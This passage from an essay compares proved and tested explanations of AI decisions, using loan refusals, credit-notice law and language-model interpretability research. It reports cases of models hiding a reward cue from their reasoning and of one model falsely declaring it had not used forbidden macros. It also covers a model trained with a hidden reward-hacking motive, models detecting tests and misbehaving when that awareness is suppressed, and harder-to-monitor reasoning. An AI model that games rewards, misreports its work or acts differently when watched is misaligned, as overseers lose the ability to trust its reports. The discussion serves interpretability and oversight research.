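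A bank might instead rely on its explanation method's track record. SHAP's error rate of 5% to 8% in the solver checks may be good enough for some purposes. But that record covers only models small enough for a solver to check, and the solver could have supplied proved explanations for those models anyway.

### Proving how the system behaves

Engineers can also prove that a system behaves safely without proving that its explanations are correct. Passengers in a self-driving car care more about it never entering a narrow stretch of road while another car is coming than about it correctly explaining a crash.

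A regulator might require that a better answer never turn an approval into a refusal. The lender's rule meets this requirement for all twelve pairs of applications that differ in exactly one answer. On a form with a hundred questions, a solver would search for one pair that breaks the requirement. If it found none, the result would protect every applicant, including those who never ask for a reason.

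Supporters of proved explanations can answer that they are already proving behaviour. "The model refuses everyone with a bad record and no guarantor" is a reason for Ben's refusal and also a property of the model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention a theorem that connects general reasons of this kind with counterexamples, the inputs that get a different output. The lender shows how it works:

| Enough for refusal | Enough for approval |
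|---|---|
| No guarantor and no steady income | Guarantor |
| No guarantor and a bad record | Steady income and a clean record |

Every entry on the left contradicts every entry on the right in at least one feature. Otherwise some applicant could satisfy one from each side, and the model would have to both refuse and approve the same person. The theorem also links explanations to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the output.

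Proving an explanation correct takes the same tools as proving something about all of a network's behaviour, so a network too large for the first is usually too large for the second. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by adding a small program that overrides the network, such as one that brakes whenever the radar detects an object within ten metres. They then only have to prove that the small program works, whatever the network does. There is no equally simple way to get a proved explanation of the network.

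Verified behaviour can therefore be a better ground for trust than verified explanations when the aim is to prevent accidents. But it covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't explain individual decisions. Even if a lender's model never penalises a better answer, Ben still doesn't know why the lender refused him.

### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge propose agreement among several explanation methods as a ground for trust, following the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses all give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

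They propose two tests. The first applies to each method alone, which must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Methods that pass then go on to a comparison with each other. Let X(z) and Y(z) be two methods' explanations of the same output z, converted to a common form, and let d measure how far apart they are. The methods agree if

d(X(z), Y(z)) < ε

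for some tolerance ε that depends on the context. They must also disagree about cases that are clearly different, since methods that always produce the same picture would agree about everything.

The tests are useful for rejecting bad methods, and several popular methods fail them. In one experiment, heat maps for trained networks looked strikingly similar to heat maps for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In another, adding a constant to the input changed the heat maps but not the network's outputs. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look nearly the same. The bank that gave Bessie and Clive the same reasons for opposite decisions would fail too.

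Passing these checks is much weaker evidence. Schuster and Boge themselves warn that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. If two methods each err in 20% of cases for unrelated reasons, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. But if the same weakness causes both sets of errors, both are wrong in the same 20%, and comparing them won't reveal the errors. LIME, SHAP and Anchors all run the model on artificially altered inputs, so their errors may well have common causes.

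Correct explanations can also disagree. Ana's approval has two proved explanations, "guarantor" and "steady income and clean record", which have no feature in common. A strict test of agreement would reject both. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, but two runs of the deletion algorithm meet that requirement and can still produce these two explanations.

Schuster and Boge turn to agreement between explanation methods because, they say, nobody has a standard for telling whether an explanation is correct. For small models, a solver provides one. Schuster and Boge leave open how closely agreement goes with correctness, and researchers could measure this directly by taking explanations on which LIME, SHAP and Anchors agree and counting how many the solver refutes.

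### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require American lenders that refuse credit to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", whatever customers think of the lender's record. Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to amendments of 1976. The amendments were meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and to let applicants correct errors and improve their applications. Because the notice is meant to be acted on, the first premise of the argument for proof holds here almost by design.

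The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, said in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed the part of Regulation B on discriminatory effects. Neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

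Lenders may choose how to find the principal reasons. In one example in the interpretation, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. This is easy with a scorecard but harder with a neural network, where the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and calculates each factor's contribution as a Shapley value. The notice then names the factors with the largest contributions.

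The choice of reference can change the notice. If the reference has a steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, Ben's record and his lack of a guarantor each account for half of his refusal. If the reference is Dan, who qualified without a guarantor, Ben's record accounts for all of it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice favours a reference close to the pass mark, since applicants need to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, though the bank's researchers used a more favourable profile in their illustration. References close to the pass mark can also give different results, because someone with Ben's income and record who has a guarantor would also only just qualify, and with that reference the missing guarantor would account for all of the refusal.

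Shanklin and colleagues find the treatment of combined effects harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only if both are present. Two other factors act independently.

| Factor | Points of blame | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
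| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. If the credit use figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help most. Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither.

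A proof could show that the bank calculated these contributions exactly, but not that they identify the "principal" reasons. A proved abductive explanation might even break the rule. Cara's left out her bad record, which may have been a principal reason.

### Two rights to an explanation in the European Union

In 2018 Rudin thought it unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice largely settled this in CK's case, where it held that a person may ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A company that describes a different procedure from the one it used does not meet this requirement, however helpful the description. In the same passage, the court requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.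 According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

The Court therefore asked for both correctness and intelligibility but did not prescribe a technical method for either. Its ruling affects ordinary credit scoring well beyond CK's phone contract. Within weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make companies aware of it.

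A second right comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article could cover Ben.

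Article 86 can apply even when a decision is only partly automated. Suppose a loan officer refuses Ben a loan partly because of the model's score and partly because of something Ben said in an interview. The bank would have to explain both the role of the score and the main elements of the refusal. A solver could prove why the model gave that score, but a proof about the model would not cover how the officer judged the interview.

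The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. It explicitly requires explanations to be intelligible but does not mention accuracy. Still, an explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision could hardly count as an explanation of it.

Article 86's starting date is less clear than its text. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties of those who provide or use high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and only particular obligations have moved. Article 86 gives a right to the people affected and is separate from the technical duties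 on high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But a bank could argue that, because the right depends on the high-risk category, it should start when the other rules for that category do.

| Law | Accuracy | Intelligibility | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Required, for the factors actually scored | Limited: the notice names factors but need not say how they counted | Not required |
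| GDPR after CK's case | Required, for the procedure actually applied | Required | Not required |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Implied | Required | Not required |

A lender could still use a proof as evidence that it had met the accuracy requirement. In CK's case, a proof of how the model reached her score from her data could have settled whether the company's account of her profile was false, provided the court could also confirm that the company had used that model and given it that data.

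## Explanations of and by language models

A lender could also drop its form and let a language model decide after reading whatever applicants write about themselves. Ben would then send a letter instead of answering three questions. This change makes it harder to prove an explanation correct, and harder even to say what the proof would have to show.

An abductive explanation of a decision about a letter would presumably have to fix some of its words and guarantee the decision whatever the other words are. Suppose the model approves Ana because her letter contains "I have a guarantor". If those words stay fixed and the rest can change, the letter could read "It is untrue that I have a guarantor", and a sensible model would refuse her. So hardly any short set of words can guarantee a decision. A vocabulary of 50,000 words also allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ different letters of 300 words. Nearly all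 of them are gibberish, and nobody has rules that would exclude them the way simple rules excluded unmarried husbands from the census data.

Language models are also far too large for a solver. The largest network in the experiments on weaker proofs for images had about 17 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 165,000 times as many. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change its answer. A lender can avoid most of the randomness by always taking the most likely next word, but removing a comma can still change the answer.

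Unlike a loan classifier, a language model can write its own explanation. If Ben asks why it refused him, it will write a fluent paragraph about his credit record. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because the model writes the explanation in the same way as the answer, with no access to information about how it arrived at that answer. If the street name in Ben's letter had tipped the decision, the explanation could still blame his credit record, because refusal letters usually do. "No access" may be slightly too strong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had planted in their internal values, but Ben needs an explanation that is more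 reliable than that.

### Testing whether written reasons are the real ones

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This looks more promising as an explanation, because the model computes its answer partly from the text it has already written. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises two tests of this reasoning. In the first, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes. The answer often stays the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on the written steps. In the second, they add a hint to the question that favours a particular answer. Models have followed such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

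Ana's approval shows a weakness of the first test. She would have got her loan without her guarantor, yet the guarantor was a true reason for the approval. Similarly, if a model gives the same answer without a written step, that step may still have been a true reason, because the model may have had a second sufficient one. The hint test is more convincing because it compares the same question with and without the suspected cause.

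Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a test of this kind on the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, and the model always gave one. When the researchers added a line of code to its instructions that awarded points for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the points. They warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, but random variation can't explain a change from never giving an even number to almost always giving one.

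That response left out the cause. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told in a training task not to use macros (short pieces of code that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line to its program falsely declaring that it had used none. Anyone who read the whole program could see the contradiction, but a street name that changed a loan decision would leave no such evidence.

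Neither case shows how often self-explanations are wrong in general, and such a figure would be hard to interpret because measures of faithfulness often disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests, which delete words and watch the output, are unsuitable for language models. A model may still label a film review positive or negative after every word expressing an opinion has been deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. They also note that merely asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. Running each version of a question many times and comparing the rates would account for randomness in the answers, but not for the effect of asking for an explanation.

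Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that doesn't need to write out its steps can leave out important ones. According to OpenAI, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

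### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Fan and colleagues add that such explanations may make people worse at spotting errors. Ajwani and colleagues had named this problem "adversarial helpfulness" in 2025.

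A loan officer who is right in 70% of cases and a model that is right in 80% can reach about 87% together if the officer accepts 95% of the model's right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. If fluent explanations raise that 40% to 90%, the two are right in

0.8 × 0.95 + (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 0.7 ≈ 80%

of cases, and the officer adds almost nothing. The explanation has to be persuasive for this to happen, but it doesn't have to be unfaithful. A model can accurately report the bad reasoning that led it to a wrong answer. Proving self-explanations faithful would therefore not remove this risk, although it would give a careful officer something real to check.

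### Understanding a network in order to prove something about it

Nobody can prove why a large language model refused Ben, but researchers have proved more modest claims about smaller networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied small transformers, the kind of network that language models use. Each had to output the largest of several numbers, and the goal was to prove that its accuracy was at least a certain level.

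The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. If it reads four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Suppose researchers work out that the network gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight to its output. Roughly speaking, they then have to check that the larger number gets more weight in each of 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. A real proof also has to allow for the weight that the smaller numbers keep, but knowing how the network works still reduces the number of cases to check.

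The proof also tests the explanation. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, a short proof based on their explanation will guarantee an accuracy far below what the network achieves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of a network's mechanism, however researchers found them. A faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee, and a simple one gives a shorter proof. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers find an explanation and then try to prove it.

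The main obstacle is that no explanation accounts for every number in a network. The unexplained numbers have no pattern, so a proof must allow for the worst case for each. Suppose there are a hundred, and each could raise or lower a score by 0.01. In practice they would mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 1. The worst-case error grows with each step of the calculation, until the guarantee rules out almost nothing. *Compact Proofs* suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with ones that hold in typical cases, which would be less like proofs.

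These transformers had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and learned nothing new about the networks from the proofs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, however, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, that would remove one obstacle to longer proofs, but the leftover errors would still add up.

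### Checking a language model's account of another system

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, use proof to test language models' explanations of other AI systems' decisions. Engineers increasingly ask for such explanations, for example when a robot has learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The robot's network is unreadable, but if its surroundings are simple enough, a model checker can calculate exactly what each action leads to.

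Suppose the vacuum cleaner is trying to reach its station on a slippery floor. If it turns right, it gets there with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise falls down the stairs. If it goes straight on, it always reaches a spot from which its best chance of getting to the station is 0.9. Going straight on is therefore better, so the explanation "it turned right because that was the best way to the station" contains a false claim.

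The researchers built seven such environments, including a four-by-four grid of slippery ice, a dam with an uncertain inflow and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. They asked three language models which action was best or worst in a given situation, how likely success was, and whether success was still possible. They used up to 20 cases per type of question, choosing ones that were likely to be hard.

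| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | 99% | 69% | 48% | 64% |
| Measuring water with jugs | 98% | 68% | 34% | 52% |
| Pickup and delivery | 90% | 75% | 48% | 57% |
| Stock trading | 90% | 78% | 34% | 45% |
| Slippery ice | 82% | 76% | 42% | 42% |
| Dam | 74% | 63% | 43% | 42% |
| Job scheduling | 59% | 64% | 54% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% | 43% | 51% |

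Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, did best on the two classic puzzles, whose solutions are widely available online, and only slightly better than chance on job scheduling. Its average score may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks. Some comparisons seem to rest on very few cases, since even random answers scored exactly 0% or 100% on them.

Gross and Spieker hope that the results indicate how far people can trust the same language models on problems that model checkers can't handle. Failing the test is a reason not to trust a model's explanations, because a model that can't tell which action is best can't reliably explain why a robot chose it. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since the questions are about the best possible behaviour and the robot may have turned right because of a quirk in its training. The researchers also point out that the results don't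 show whether a language model's answer reflects its own computation.

### Translating internal activity into text

Other researchers have given up on proof and try to make the inside of a large model readable. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. *LatentQA* trains a second model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use a natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a few lines of text, and the second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ resemble h, as measured by

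1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The autoencoder's texts have led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This prompted the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

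They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its trainers had given a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor that could read the texts identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

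But the texts also contain false claims about the conversation, including made-up quotes, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score cannot show whether an explanation is true. Suppose an explanation claims that an activation occurs with apologetic words such as "sorry", and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the second network to recover the activation. If the second claim, about what the activation does, were false but led the network to the same reconstruction, the score would be just as high.

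Their standard for a better test is an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas and replaced them with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the features had not represented the state, replacing them would probably not have changed the answer in this way.

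The critique is right about the score, but the researchers also had other evidence. In the odd-number test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but they doubt that it shows a belief about rewards, since an instruction to avoid even numbers could have had the same effect.

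Their objection is strongest where nobody can look up the answer. The autoencoder's texts suggested that Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In several experiments, such signs became more or less frequent when researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and they tended to become rarer when the questions were rewritten to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might only reflect how artificial the question looked. Their caution is supported by the original paper, in which the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them about designing tests. Some texts named the benchmark, which is harder to explain this way, but the network that writes the texts is itself a language model and may have guessed the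 name.

They propose that each text should separate what identifies an activation from what the activation supposedly does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the activation. This seems practical, since the researchers have already used that technique.

### Judging tools by what they find

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations have proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team still considers such tools too unreliable to be a main defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*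 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which it measures progress by results on concrete tasks.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of that article, broadly agrees with the change and gives an example of its benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in a test, but it misbehaved in 8% of cases when researchers subtracted the part of its activations that represented being tested. The review's objection is that success at a useful task can stop reflecting progress towards the real goal without anyone noticing. For example, an auditor might get better at finding motives that researchers planted but no better at finding those that arise by accident. People have to judge how far a good test result extends, because it doesn't come with a stated scope as a proof does.

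### If no proof is available

Someone who demands proved explanations could conclude that the lender must not use the language model at all. The best argument for this is that Ben is owed the true reason, and the lender could give it by going back to its old rule, whose loan decisions anyone could check. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI as a whole is ahead of efforts to understand it. A persuasive but unreliable explanation may also be worse than none, since it discourages Ben from appealing.

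Loan officers can't prove their explanations either. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly swapped the pictures. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. But a court can question a loan officer, and each officer handles a limited number of applications, while one model may decide all of them. A ban is therefore reasonable where a checkable model performs about as well. It makes little sense for translating a letter, because people can judge the translation without knowing how the model produced it.

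A second answer is to restrict what the model does. It could read Ben's letter and fill in three fields: steady income (yes), clean record (no) and guarantor (no). The old rule would then be applied to those entries, and a solver could prove the reason for the decision. The proof wouldn't show that the model had read the letter correctly, but Ben could correct a wrong entry. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest that a medical model should present evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also want language models to put faithful explanations into plain words, with a check that the rewording hasn't changed what they say.

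This approach keeps much of the benefit and requires proof only for a part small enough to be proved correct. It works less well when most of the judgement goes into reading the text. If the model has to decide whether irregular freelance work counts as a steady income, the three fields leave out the judgement that matters. Similarly, one-sided evidence may persuade a doctor as much as a wrong diagnosis would.

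The remaining answer is to accept explanations that have been tested but not proved. The best argument for this is that companies already use these models, and imperfect tools have found faults that would have remained if proof had been required, such as the mistranslated training data. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects the argument that reliable safeguards can come only from looking inside a model, calling it an "isolated demand for rigor". The same complaint applies to a rule that accepts drugs and aircraft on the basis of tests but requires proof for explanations.

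However, the conclusions people can draw from a test depend on its error rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%, which is almost no reassurance, although finding a motive would be valuable. Šekrst and Geld would set stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Researchers who are only looking for ideas could use an untested text with a published error rate, but a claim about what an activation does would have to pass an experimental test on the model before it could be used in an audit.
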